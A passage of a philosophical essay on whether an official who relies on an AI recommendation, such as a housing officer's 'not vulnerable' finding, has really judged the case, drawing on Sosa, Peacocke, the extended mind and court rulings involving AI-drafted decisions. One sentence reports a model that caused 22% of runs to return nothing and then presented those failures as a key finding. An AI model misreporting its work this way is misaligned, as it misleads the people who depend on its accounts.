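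Judges vary a good deal in how well they use information missing from the data. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom predicted better than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release people when the case file showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave.

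Comparisons between judges and algorithms are also mixed, and which is more accurate depends on the court's tool and its judges. Judges in one study released defendants with an estimated risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In a simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. But another study found that the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool used in many US courts, misclassified defendants more often than judges working alone.

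*I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026), a comment on an article by Zoe McCallum, suggests that people can sense far more than they can name. Downes grants that humans are more biased than AI systems and more easily swayed by the time of day, but he says that human judgment is informed by countless small variations that abstract systems miss. He is claiming that *U* is very large. If he were right, experts' ratings should predict outcomes that a formula misses, but the studies Kuncel and colleagues summarise tested for this extra accuracy and found very little. It may exist in some settings, but an official who relies on it should be able to point to a record of success.

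Which facts a tool can use also depends on the technology. A language model can read the doctor's letter, which a points scheme cannot, so much of what only the officer used to know is now available to the tool. It still lacks whatever nobody has written down. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. That suggests the officer could help most by asking the applicant who looks after him and putting the answer on the file.

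### How current AI systems perform

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested language models on reasonableness, a legal standard about as open as vulnerability. They asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about amounts, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. Each model answered every question twenty times and was told to return a number and no reasoning.

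The models' answers broadly followed the human ones but were much more uniform. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours to the landlord question. Their answers also tended to favour governments and companies. The median model answer allowed 12 weeks before a criminal trial, compared with 6 for people, and 12 months for a clause barring a former employee from joining a competitor, again compared with 6. For detaining an immigrant before deportation, the median was 90 days for models and 10 for people. Patel and colleagues write that the typical model answer was not wildly different from the human one on any question, which is hard to reconcile with this ninefold gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may answer differently, especially if they are allowed to reason.

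In the terms of *Noise*, the models look like an instrument with little scatter and some bias. That description assumes that the median person is right, and the people in the study were online volunteers who spent under seven minutes on the whole survey. Patel and colleagues did not measure legal correctness, because these questions have no uniquely correct number. They also consider the models' uniformity a drawback, since the models treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. Someone who thinks of judgment as measurement would consider it an improvement. The two sides disagree about whether variation between people is part of a standard like reasonableness or a fault in how people apply it.

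The research group Epoch AI had a clearer standard, because it tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an October round in which six models did jobs such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch graded the results against the criteria it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over. The best two models scored 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks involving judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

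By November newer models were available. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

On the accuracy view, Epoch is right to keep people on these tasks for now because people do them better, but it would lose that reason if AI caught up. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has since partly automated that step.

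### When nobody knows the right answer

Errors can be counted only if the right answer is known, and often it isn't. If the council houses the applicant, it will never learn whether he would have come to harm on the street. Courts have the same difficulty, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Records of outcomes may also measure the wrong thing. Studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or convictions, which depend partly on how much policing there is.

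A single accuracy figure can mislead even when the records are good. If only 5% of applicants were vulnerable, a tool that returned "not vulnerable" for everyone would be 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report how well a tool ranks people. The usual measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who didn't. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect tool. According to *Man and machine*, a review of six US pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Tools in that range are useful, but their results are much less certain than a label on a screen suggests.

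Better data could ease these problems, but it would not settle what counts as vulnerable. That depends partly on how much hardship a community should expect a homeless person to bear, and no later event will show that the council judged this correctly.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein partly answer this by pointing out that noise can be measured without knowing the truth. If two officers reach opposite findings on the same file, at least one of them is wrong, and the council can work on that disagreement before anyone settles who was right. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the tool that refuses everyone has no noise, however many of its refusals are wrong.

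Another response is to have careful people supply the correct answers, as Epoch did when it wrote its grading criteria. A council could have experienced officers decide a few hundred files slowly, then score the tool against their decisions. Accuracy would then mean agreement with those officers, and somebody would have to decide that they were the right people to agree with. At some point a person has to judge without an answer key. This seems to me the best objection to treating accuracy as the whole of judgment, but it shows only that somebody must judge in a sense that a score cannot capture. The panel that sets the standard could do that years before this applicant applies.

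### What the word "human" adds

Another problem for the view is that an officer who signs whatever the tool returns, without reading it, is exactly as accurate as the tool. If accuracy is all there is to judgment, such an officer with an excellent tool is an excellent judge, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that the tool made the assessment and the officer passed it on.

Many defenders of the view would accept that and ask why it matters. They say that if the officer's involvement makes the findings no more accurate, calling the decision "human" adds nothing of value. Woods (2022) argues in *Robophobia* that people worry a great deal about machines' bias against humans but hardly at all about humans' bias against machines. He thinks the second bias harms people because it leads them to reject systems that would serve them better. In the worked example, a council that insisted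 on the officer's estimate would more than triple its mean squared error, and the larger errors would harm homeless applicants.

Formulas may have an advantage even when they are no more accurate than people. A comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a set of online notes on this research, points out that risk formulas are more explicit and public than what goes on in a judge's head, so citizens can control and improve them over time. This is a good argument for a points scheme but a much weaker one for a language model, whose workings are not public in that way.

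Susienka would reply that the applicant loses something even if the machine is right, because nobody has understood what the refusal will do to him. A defender of accuracy can agree that this is a loss and ask how many mistaken refusals we should accept to avoid it. People who insist on a human decision should answer that question.

The defender still hasn't shown that the applicant has no reason to care what the officer did. The applicant's legal safeguards depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved, and the tool's success rate doesn't establish that. Even with excellent figures for ten thousand earlier cases, a council might be unable to tell him whether anyone had considered his case.

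## The view that a recommendation becomes a person's judgment when they make it their own

On the endorsement view, somebody judged the applicant's case if the officer made "not vulnerable" their own answer. People who hold this view can agree with Smith that the tool judged nothing. They distinguish the act of judging from its content, which is the claim judged to be true. They say a tool can supply the content while the officer does the judging.

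People already treat a colleague's advice in this way. If a more experienced officer looks at the file and says the man isn't vulnerable, and the first officer thinks about it and agrees, the finding is the first officer's judgment, even though a colleague suggested it. In Antonia Peacocke's *A Simpler Model of Judgment* (2024), someone asks a neighbour whether there is traffic on the bridge. Asking her is a means of answering the question, and the person who asks can then make a judgment about the traffic. If a judgment had to originate with the person who makes it, officers would make hardly any, since they get the medical facts from doctors and the legal test from Parliament.

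The view also explains why the officer who passes on whatever an excellent tool returns has not made a judgment. This officer has not answered the question about the applicant.

### Endorsing, guessing, going along and signing

In the sense this view requires, a person endorses a recommendation when they affirm its conclusion as their own answer, are confident enough to stand by it, and are ready to give it up if the reasons for it turn out to be bad.

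An officer who guesses gives an answer without the confidence to stand by it. An officer who goes along with the tool acts as if its conclusion were true without affirming it, perhaps because the manager dislikes disagreement with the software. An officer can sign the letter in any of these states of mind.

### Sosa's account of judgment

According to Neta's (2015) review, the philosopher Ernest Sosa's book *Judgment and Agency* treats judgment as an exercise of agency, something a person does. Like an archer's shot, a judgment can succeed, and it can show competence. Sosa calls a success "apt" when it results from that competence. The introduction to Sosa and Salles's interview *Sosa's Way* illustrates why this matters by noting that people prefer an excellent diagnosis to a mere guess.

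In Sosa's theory, competence combines skill, shape and situation. The housing officer has the skill if they know how to read a medical letter and apply the legal test. They are in good shape if they are awake and sober. The situation is favourable if the file is complete and the papers in it are the applicant's. If the file contained another man's letter, an officer could read the letter skilfully and correctly conclude that the applicant is not vulnerable, but the conclusion would be right by luck.

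Sosa also requires a person who judges to be trying to get the answer right aptly, meaning through competence. Affirming a claim in an attempt to be correct is not enough. An officer who accepts "not vulnerable" as probably true, without caring whether they are in a position to say so, would not be judging.

Peacocke replies that a judgment need only be an affirmation that a person makes in an attempt to answer a question correctly. Sosa's definition requires everyone who judges to have the concept of aptness, but an officer could decide homelessness cases for thirty years without having that concept. Sosa therefore needs good reasons for the extra requirement, and Peacocke examines three.

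One of them concerns luck. Barney looks at the only real barn in a district full of fakes and correctly judges that it is a barn. Sosa held in 2015 that Barney lacks the better kind of knowledge, because he doesn't know that he could not easily be wrong. In 2021 Sosa accepted that people may take such background conditions for granted and that Barney can have this knowledge after all. He now says that Barney lacks a further kind, "secure" knowledge. So aiming at competence does not remove the luck it was supposed to remove.

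Sosa also says that people who don't consider whether their evidence is sufficient are competent only by luck. Peacocke grants that considering this matters, but an officer can do it by asking whether one letter is enough to establish how ill the man is, without thinking about the officer's own performance. And if every competent attempt needed another attempt to guide it, the guiding attempt would need one too.

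Sosa argues that the simpler definition would count guesses as judgments. A quiz contestant who picks an answer at random is trying to be right, as is a patient who reads out blurred letters on an eye chart. But Sosa concedes that someone who makes an educated guess also aims at some degree of competence, so his own definition has trouble excluding guesses. He then says that guessers lack confidence. Peacocke answers that how confident people are is a separate matter from what they are aiming at. This seems right, but then her definition doesn't exclude guesses either, so endorsement needs a separate requirement of confidence.

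The remaining argument is about suspending judgment, as when an officer says "I can't tell from this file". Sosa wants to assess this by the same standards as judgment, so he gives both the aim of affirming an answer if and only if one would do so aptly. Peacocke instead assesses the person's method, which doesn't require adding a second aim. For example, someone who asks the neighbour about traffic might suspend judgment whenever the neighbour sounds shy. If the neighbour is often shy for no reason, the method is worse because it misses correct answers.

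Peacocke's replies are convincing about what judgment is, but Sosa's account of competence is still useful for saying when a judgment is good. The officer can judge without reflecting on their own abilities, but they must be trying to answer the question about this man. An officer whose only aim is to clear forty files by five o'clock isn't doing that. Peacocke's treatment of suspension also shows how to criticise an officer who consults a tool. If the officer's method never leads them to request another letter from the doctor, they will answer some questions without enough evidence in the file.

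### Whether the tool can be part of the officer's mind

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that the officer may not need to adopt the tool's conclusion, because the tool is already part of the officer's thinking. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if people would call it thinking when it happened inside the head. One of the paper's examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate a falling shape on the screen to see whether it will fit. Choosing the button and turning the shape takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 to turn it in the imagination.

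Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he learns. He wants to visit a museum, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. They say he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with a normal memory believes it before recalling it.

Four features make the entries in Otto's notebook count as his beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and the entries are there because he consciously accepted them in the past. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that past acceptance is necessary. They would be much less willing to say that Otto believed the contents of a guidebook he consulted once.

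The housing tool is easy to consult, and if the council runs it on every application, the officer rarely decides without it. But the finding about this man is new, so the officer has never accepted it before. The requirement of automatic acceptance causes more trouble. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Otto doesn't check his notebook, whereas people should check a language model because it tends to express too much confidence. They conclude that a language model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". This requirement has a perverse result in the housing office, where the officer who accepts every output unread comes closest to having the tool as part of their mind.

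The condition that a person must accept information automatically may be too strict. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a man called Dotto who always remembers people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. He doesn't accept these memories automatically, yet they are surely in his mind. Margondai and colleagues prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic acceptance. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts to its user. The user may lose the skill it replaces, become dependent on it or be manipulated through it.

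In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider whether a language model could itself have an extended memory. Their example is "Digital Andy", a model that answers questions with the help of a database of 58 of Clark's publications. The model already knew some of Clark's work, but they decided that this mattered little provided it really used the passages from the database. A more serious difficulty was that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas a separate app looks up the passages and gives them to the model. Since the app starts and finishes the process, one could equally call the model part of the app. Smart concludes that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, though the three disagree about how much the app's role matters.

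The housing officer may be in Digital Andy's position. If the council's software sends every application to the tool and shows the officer the result, the officer never decides to consult it. It is then as easy to describe the officer as part of the council's system as to describe the tool as part of the officer's mind. According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, researchers on "distributed cognition" study how people, tools and established practices share mental work, and do not treat the individual as the only unit of study.

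An officer who discusses a case with a language model, asking questions and revising ideas, looks more like Otto. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) suggests that a system may take part in a user's thinking when the user repeatedly relies on it in this way. It adds that philosophers still disagree about when a system that someone interacts with closely becomes part of that person's mind.

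Even if some tools qualify, beliefs of this kind would not give the applicant what he wants. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook places the museum on 51st Street, and they say he believes it is there. If the housing tool were part of the officer's mind and its supplier changed the cut-off overnight, the officer could wake with new beliefs about dozens of applicants without having considered any of them.

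*AI as IA* (2025) discusses a similar problem, that people who follow AI moral advisers may not be acting authentically. One reply it considers is that the adviser's reasoning becomes the user's own once the adviser is part of the user's mind. A more modest proposal is that users follow the advice only after carefully considering the adviser's justification. This proposal doesn't depend on whether a device can be part of someone's mind, and it is closer to what the housing officer can do.

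### Evaluating the recommendation as a reason

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina argues that people who make decisions with AI are obliged to evaluate its output as a reason for action. Babushkina distinguishes responsibility *for* a decision, which means answering for its consequences, from responsibility *in* making it, which means taking care in how one reaches it. For example, an officer may be willing to take the blame for a mistaken refusal without having done anything to prevent it.

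Her example is a person who must decide whether to adopt an animal without seeing it. An AI system examines a photograph and reports a percentage for "dog". Its advertised success rate is high, but all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so, unknown to the person, it relies on snow to identify a wolf.

Babushkina works back from the action to the reasons for it. It is right to adopt the animal only if it really is a dog. The person cannot check this directly and has to act on a belief, so they have a good reason to adopt the animal only if they have a good reason for the belief. The only reason available here is the system's output. If that isn't a good reason, the person doesn't yet know enough to choose. Saying "I thought it was a dog" afterwards would not be an adequate explanation, because the person would also have to say what made the system worth believing.

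The officer can ask the same question about the label "not vulnerable". Suppose the tool scores applicants mainly on how many documents they supply, so a man with a single doctor's letter gets a low score. The label would then have the same wording as the legal finding but be weak evidence for it.

Babushkina also concludes that nobody should use AI in decisions without some additional way of checking the truth, since a correct belief based on such a system is largely a matter of luck. That is reasonable for a system that nobody has tested on cases without snow, but too strong for a tool that a council has tested on its own applicants. A doctor's letter doesn't guarantee the truth either. The obligation to evaluate the output still applies, but it doesn't settle whether the officer needs only good grounds for trusting the tool or must also weigh the reasons about the man. It makes most sense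 as a condition for judging well, because an officer who neglects it may still be trying to answer the question correctly, and so be judging in Peacocke's sense, but with a poor method.

### A counterfactual test

Since a signature doesn't show whether the officer endorsed the finding, it helps to ask whether the officer's conclusion would have changed if the case or the reasons had been different. This test has to keep the recommendation fixed and change only what the officer could have found out, because even an officer who signs everything unread will reach different conclusions when the tool returns different outputs. In each row below, the tool still returns "not vulnerable".

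| What is different | Officer who reads and agrees | Officer who agrees unread | Officer who checks only for typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's letter reports a recent suicide attempt | Reconsiders | Signs | Signs |
| The council warns staff that the tool ignores doctors' letters | Reads the letter again | May stop, may sign | May stop, may sign |
| The applicant's surname contains a mistake | May correct it | Signs | Corrects it |

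The officer who reads the letter and agrees with the tool passes the test because the officer would have disagreed about a sicker applicant. Reading the letter doesn't guarantee a pass, because some people would find a way to agree with the tool whatever the letter said.

If an officer agrees with the tool's finding without reading this man's file, nothing in the file could have changed the officer's conclusion. But if the council's warning would have made the officer stop, the officer does hold a view about the tool's reliability and may sincerely believe the finding because of it. That view is a judgment about the tool, even if the officer has not yet made one about the man.

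An officer who checks only for typing errors is harder to spot. The council's records may show that the officer spent ten minutes on the file and made two corrections, and the letter would have been different if the file had been different. But the officer responded only to typing errors, which have no bearing on whether the man is vulnerable, and so judged only whether the letter was properly typed.

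Given that the officer affirms the answer, the test is whether that affirmation depended on the case. It concerns the officer's conclusion, not what the council does, so the officer could still have judged the case even if a manager would have forced the refusal through anyway. Passing the test does not prove that somebody judged, because the tool's own output also depends on the facts.

Nobody can repeat the original decision with a different doctor's letter, but a council could put a few altered files with wrong recommendations into officers' ordinary work and see who notices. The council would learn about the officers' habits, which are some evidence of how they handled the applicant's file.

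### Endorsement that is sincere but empty

An officer might sincerely affirm the finding and still have contributed nothing to it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how this could happen. In belief offloading, a person adopts a belief because of an AI system's output, acts on it, and continues to hold it over time. The person may feel fully autonomous throughout, because people don't always notice what caused their beliefs. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a language model where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually identifies with a "posh" group, although their own beliefs might have led them to a cheaper shop.

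A language model's summary could influence the housing officer in the same way. Suppose it describes the applicant's depression as "managed with medication". The officer reads the doctor's letter with that phrase in mind, finds nothing alarming and agrees. The officer seems to be weighing the evidence, but the summary has already affected which parts of it look important.

A little evidence suggests that people can put their names to text they have barely taken in. Margondai and colleagues report an experiment with 54 people. In the first session, 83% of those who wrote an essay with a language model could not quote accurately from their essay just afterwards. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most, and other researchers have criticised its analysis. People may also believe what an essay argues without being able to quote it.

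Defenders of the endorsement view can reply that a belief isn't empty just because it depends on a source. Guingrich and colleagues try to separate offloading from ordinary testimony on the grounds that the AI system generates or frames a claim the person would not have produced independently. But the officer would not have produced the diagnosis independently either, and accepting it from the doctor is not a failure to judge. An endorsement is empty when nothing about the case could have changed the person's mind. The officer's agreement did depend on the man's condition if a letter reporting a suicide attempt would have changed the officer's mind despite the reassuring summary, but not if the officer would have read the attempt as one more symptom under control.

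A drawback of this reply is that officers cannot always tell by introspection whether they would have changed their minds. Anyone who accepts the view must therefore accept that people can be wrong about which judgments are their own. An officer who honestly says "I considered this man's case" may be mistaken, and so may one who has never used a tool but has refused every applicant with depression for ten years.

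## The view that law and institutions settle who has judged

On the institutional view, an applicant can know who judged his case even if the officer can't tell whether the file would have changed their mind. Parliament gave the council the power to decide whether he is vulnerable, the council delegated that decision to the officer, and the officer made it by signing the letter. The council has therefore judged him through its officer and has to answer for the result.

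People who hold this view think an act done in an office counts as a judgment in public life because rules give it that status. They accept that officials think, and hope that they think well, but thinking alone has no force over anyone else. For example, a colleague's careful opinion of a homeless man's file does not get him housing.

### Judging as an act of office

The philosopher John Searle gave a formula for facts of this kind in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995): X counts as Y in context C. Printed paper counts as money, and a few words from a registrar make a couple married, because people accept the rules that give them this effect. The couple is married even if the registrar was thinking about something else. On the institutional view, a refusal letter works the same way, and the officer's state of mind matters only if the rules make it relevant.

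Unlike a marriage, a judgment is also supposed to be right, and an institution can make a ruling final without making it correct. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling settles the score even when it is mistaken, but the scorer is still supposed to apply the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose to say, people would be playing a different game.

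Large institutions already treat one person's acts as another's. The Australian Parliament gave the power to waive interest on late tax to the Commissioner, who could never have handled all the requests. The Commissioner passed the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and officers around the country exercise it in the Deputy's name. Taxpayers receive letters with the signature block of a Deputy who has not seen their requests. Some Australian statutes even let a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own. If the law can attribute a Hobart tax officer's conclusion to a Deputy Commissioner, it is hard to see why it could not attribute a program's output to an office as well.

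Courts with several judges are perhaps the best example for this view. In July 2026, three South African judges dismissed an appeal, two for one set of reasons and the third for another. The order is the court's, although no single line of thought led to it. This is a puzzle for the endorsement view, which attributes a judgment to the person whose answer it was, because three people agreed on the order but differed in their reasons. The institutional view avoids the puzzle because the rules determine how the judges' votes become the act of the court.

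The view also helps applicants. If a refusal counted as a judgment only when the officer had thought in the right way, an applicant would have to prove how the officer thought before knowing whether there was anything to challenge. Under this view, a dated refusal letter from the council is enough to show that there is a decision to challenge.

### The letter nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether a letter that no official had read before it went out contained a decision. Mr Pintarich had filed several years' tax returns late, and by November 2014 he owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest.

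The request went to an officer, Celantano, who spoke to both men. He agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax by the end of January and meant to consider the interest later. He then typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter he did not look at. According to the letter, the office would accept $839,115.43, and this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The payment covered his tax and about $17,000 more, so the letter appeared to waive about $318,000 in interest. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

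All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000. Since nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed, the tax office was free to decide the matter later. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair to Pintarich but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

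Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether "the world at large" would understand the resulting act as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to waive the interest, and intended to send Pintarich a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an official could disown such a letter by saying he had meant something else.

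Kerr also pointed out that the same gap between intention and act arises in courts. A court's order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judges intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips. There are limits, since a dog catcher who sends out a tax demand has not made a decision. Within those limits, an official can decide something without thinking about it. Kerr cited an earlier case in which two organisations had asked a council for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council approved one application, and a court held that it had thereby refused the other. The majority answered that this was a special case, because granting one application necessarily meant rejecting the other.

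The majority's ruling stands, because Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, regrets this and doubts that such cases will be rare. She cites a 2017 list of 29 legal provisions allowing computers to make decisions for Australian federal agencies. Kerr similarly wrote that the usual expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

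Kerr's argument about what the tax office should have to stand by seems stronger than the majority's, because Pintarich and his bank could rely only on what the office sent them. But Kerr's test shows only that the office committed itself, not that anybody judged that the interest should be waived. It would be strange to say that Celantano, who had deliberately left that question open, had judged it. If the majority were wrong, their mistake was to require a judgment before there could be a decision.

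The homeless applicant does not want his letter to count as a decision. On the majority's test, he could argue that nobody reached a conclusion about him, so the council still has to decide. This argument would probably fail, because an officer who signs a refusal without reading it usually does intend to refuse, whereas Celantano intended something different from what his letter conveyed. Forming that intention takes very little thought, but the majority did not say how much is required. On Kerr's test, the refusal is plainly a decision, and the applicant can challenge it. An English court would not have to follow either test.

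### Rulings that a machine may have written

Celantano's template was simple software that filled in a form. Since then, courts have had to deal with rulings whose reasoning may have come from a language model.

The Quebec Superior Court (2026) annulled an arbitration award in April on the ground that the arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose, had handed his task to an AI system. The dispute involved residential care providers and a Montreal health authority, and it depended on a contractual deadline for giving notice of a disagreement. The arbitrator upheld the deadline, citing one article and four earlier rulings that did not exist.

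The court annulled the award because of a fault in the procedure, not for any error of law. Quebec judges may not reopen the merits of an arbitration, even if the arbitrator misread a mandatory rule, and this judge thought Quebec law could accept the result. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to have him decide. He could use clerks and research assistants, and could consult colleagues, provided that he remained responsible for drafting the reasons. The judge's practical reason for this rule was that people often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to write down why it was right.

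*ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, reports what appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an arbitration award drafted by AI. The ruling supports the institutional view in one respect, because the outcome depended on whether the text came from the person who held the office. If the arbitrator had written the same award himself, legal errors included, it would probably have stood.

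To apply that rule, however, the judge had to find out what the office-holder had done. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had abdicated his role of reviewing the result. His evidence was the invented references, which support the second conclusion better than the first. Nobody who had looked up the four rulings could have cited them. But the arbitrator might have decided about the deadline himself and then asked a language model for something to support his decision, which would mean that he did judge the case but failed to check his sources. The court needed only to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities, and the invented references were the sole legal support for the award.

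The Quebec Superior Court limited its ruling, noting that an award could survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little, or only on a minor issue. The health authority had also relied on cases in which Canada's Federal Court rejected complaints about Chinook, a tool that displays information from visa applications to immigration officers. The judge answered that those complaints had failed because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision, so the officer's position alone was not enough in those cases either.

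The South African appeal was *FJL v TGO* (2026), in the High Court. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge refused, and ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The judgment on that order cited a case that does not exist, gave the wrong references for real cases, and attributed passages to cases that did not contain them. The father's lawyers listed the errors, and the mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate.

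Judge Wright, with whom Judge Mahosi agreed, held that the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Both sides had accepted that the errors did not make the order void. This is close to the accuracy view, but adds that the order had been a real order all along.

Judge Opperman agreed with the result but not with this way of reaching it, and wrote that a judgment must reflect the judge's "considered view". Opperman did not find that the acting judge had used AI, although that was "the most plausible explanation" for the invented case. If the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. The evidence did not show this, so Opperman reconsidered the application using real law and reached the same order. Opperman also proposed to send the matter to the body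 that disciplines lawyers, because the acting judge was still a practising lawyer.

Opperman looked for cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had openly left the outcome to generative AI, and found none. Courts there distinguish between using AI to assist a judge and letting it decide the case. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and called it "jolly useful", but he did not ask it who should win.

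In the South African High Court case, Opperman also quotes a much stricter ruling from July 2026, in which India's Supreme Court declared that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the outcome. One hallucinated case can therefore undo a judgment in India, whereas in Quebec the result depends on how central the invented material was, and in the South African case the order stood despite a dozen errors.

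The courts differ mainly about the remedy, though a defender of the institutional view can take this variety as confirmation, because each legal system settles for itself what counts as judging. The Indian judges, the Quebec judge and Opperman all object to a decision-maker who put their name to reasons they had not checked. That objection would make little sense if holding the office were enough to count as judging.

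These rules are also hard to enforce. *The right to a human judge*, an article from the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, points out that the errors came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations. South African law keeps a judge's deliberations confidential and makes no provision for disclosing how a judge drafted a ruling. The Quebec judge had used the secrecy of deliberation as a reason why arbitrators may not delegate, but that secrecy also makes delegation difficult to prove. A judge who used a better model, or checked the references, would leave no such errors to find, even if the model had decided who won.

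A Nevada ruling comes nearest to the pure institutional view. Berman (2026) describes it in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*. A man named Phillips sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his divorce case, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI to rule on his motions. Judges are immune from such lawsuits for their judicial acts, but Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act.

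Phillips had little evidence that the judge had used AI. According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, the judge had rejected five of his motions because they lacked a required heading in capital letters. Phillips said that his motions included the heading, but not in capitals, and that a human reader would have noticed it. The federal court did not decide whether the judge had used AI, and Berman sees nothing in its decision to support the claim. The court dismissed the case in August 2026 because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute arose from a case before her, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside her chambers.

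By this reasoning, a ruling that came entirely from a machine would still be a judicial act if a judge issued it. But immunity also covers judges who act maliciously or exceed their authority. It exists to make disappointed litigants appeal instead of suing the judge, and Yona notes that an appeal remains their proper route. The court therefore decided whom Phillips could sue, not who had thought about his motions.

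In another American example, the evidence comes from the judge rather than from a litigant's suspicions. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published a letter from Judge Wingate, a US federal judge, about an order he issued in July 2025. He explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the draft went out before anyone had checked it. It became the court's order as soon as it was issued, although the checking that should have made it the judge's own view had not yet taken place.

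### When the parties agree to a machine's draft

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025, at first for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and finalises it. Both parties must agree to this beforehand. Feiner (2026), in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, describes the work of the association's head, Bridget McCormack, who used to review lower judges' mistakes as chief justice of Michigan. The AI arbitrator would make mistakes too, but unlike many judges it would have enough time for its cases.

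The arbitrator in Quebec and the human reviewer in the American scheme could each receive a machine's draft, read it and sign it. The American award would be valid and the Quebec one was not, because the American parties had agreed to the machine's part, whereas the Quebec parties had agreed to have a particular man decide. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so a defender of the institutional view can explain the difference without comparing the two people's thoughts.

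But the agreement does not determine whether the American reviewer judges. A reviewer who signed every draft unread would break the promise of human review, and the parties would have a complaint much like the one in Quebec. If they had agreed to a machine's award with no reviewer, they would have no complaint, but nobody would say that a human had judged their case. Consent changes what people are entitled to, but the housing applicant has not chosen his officer or agreed to the tool, so the council cannot use consent as a defence.

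### The human involvement that statutes require

Under data protection law, by contrast, a decision such as an unread refusal can be made without any human judgment, and people subject to such a decision have additional rights.

In the UK, the test is in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and has applied since 5 February 2026. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their health or behaviour.

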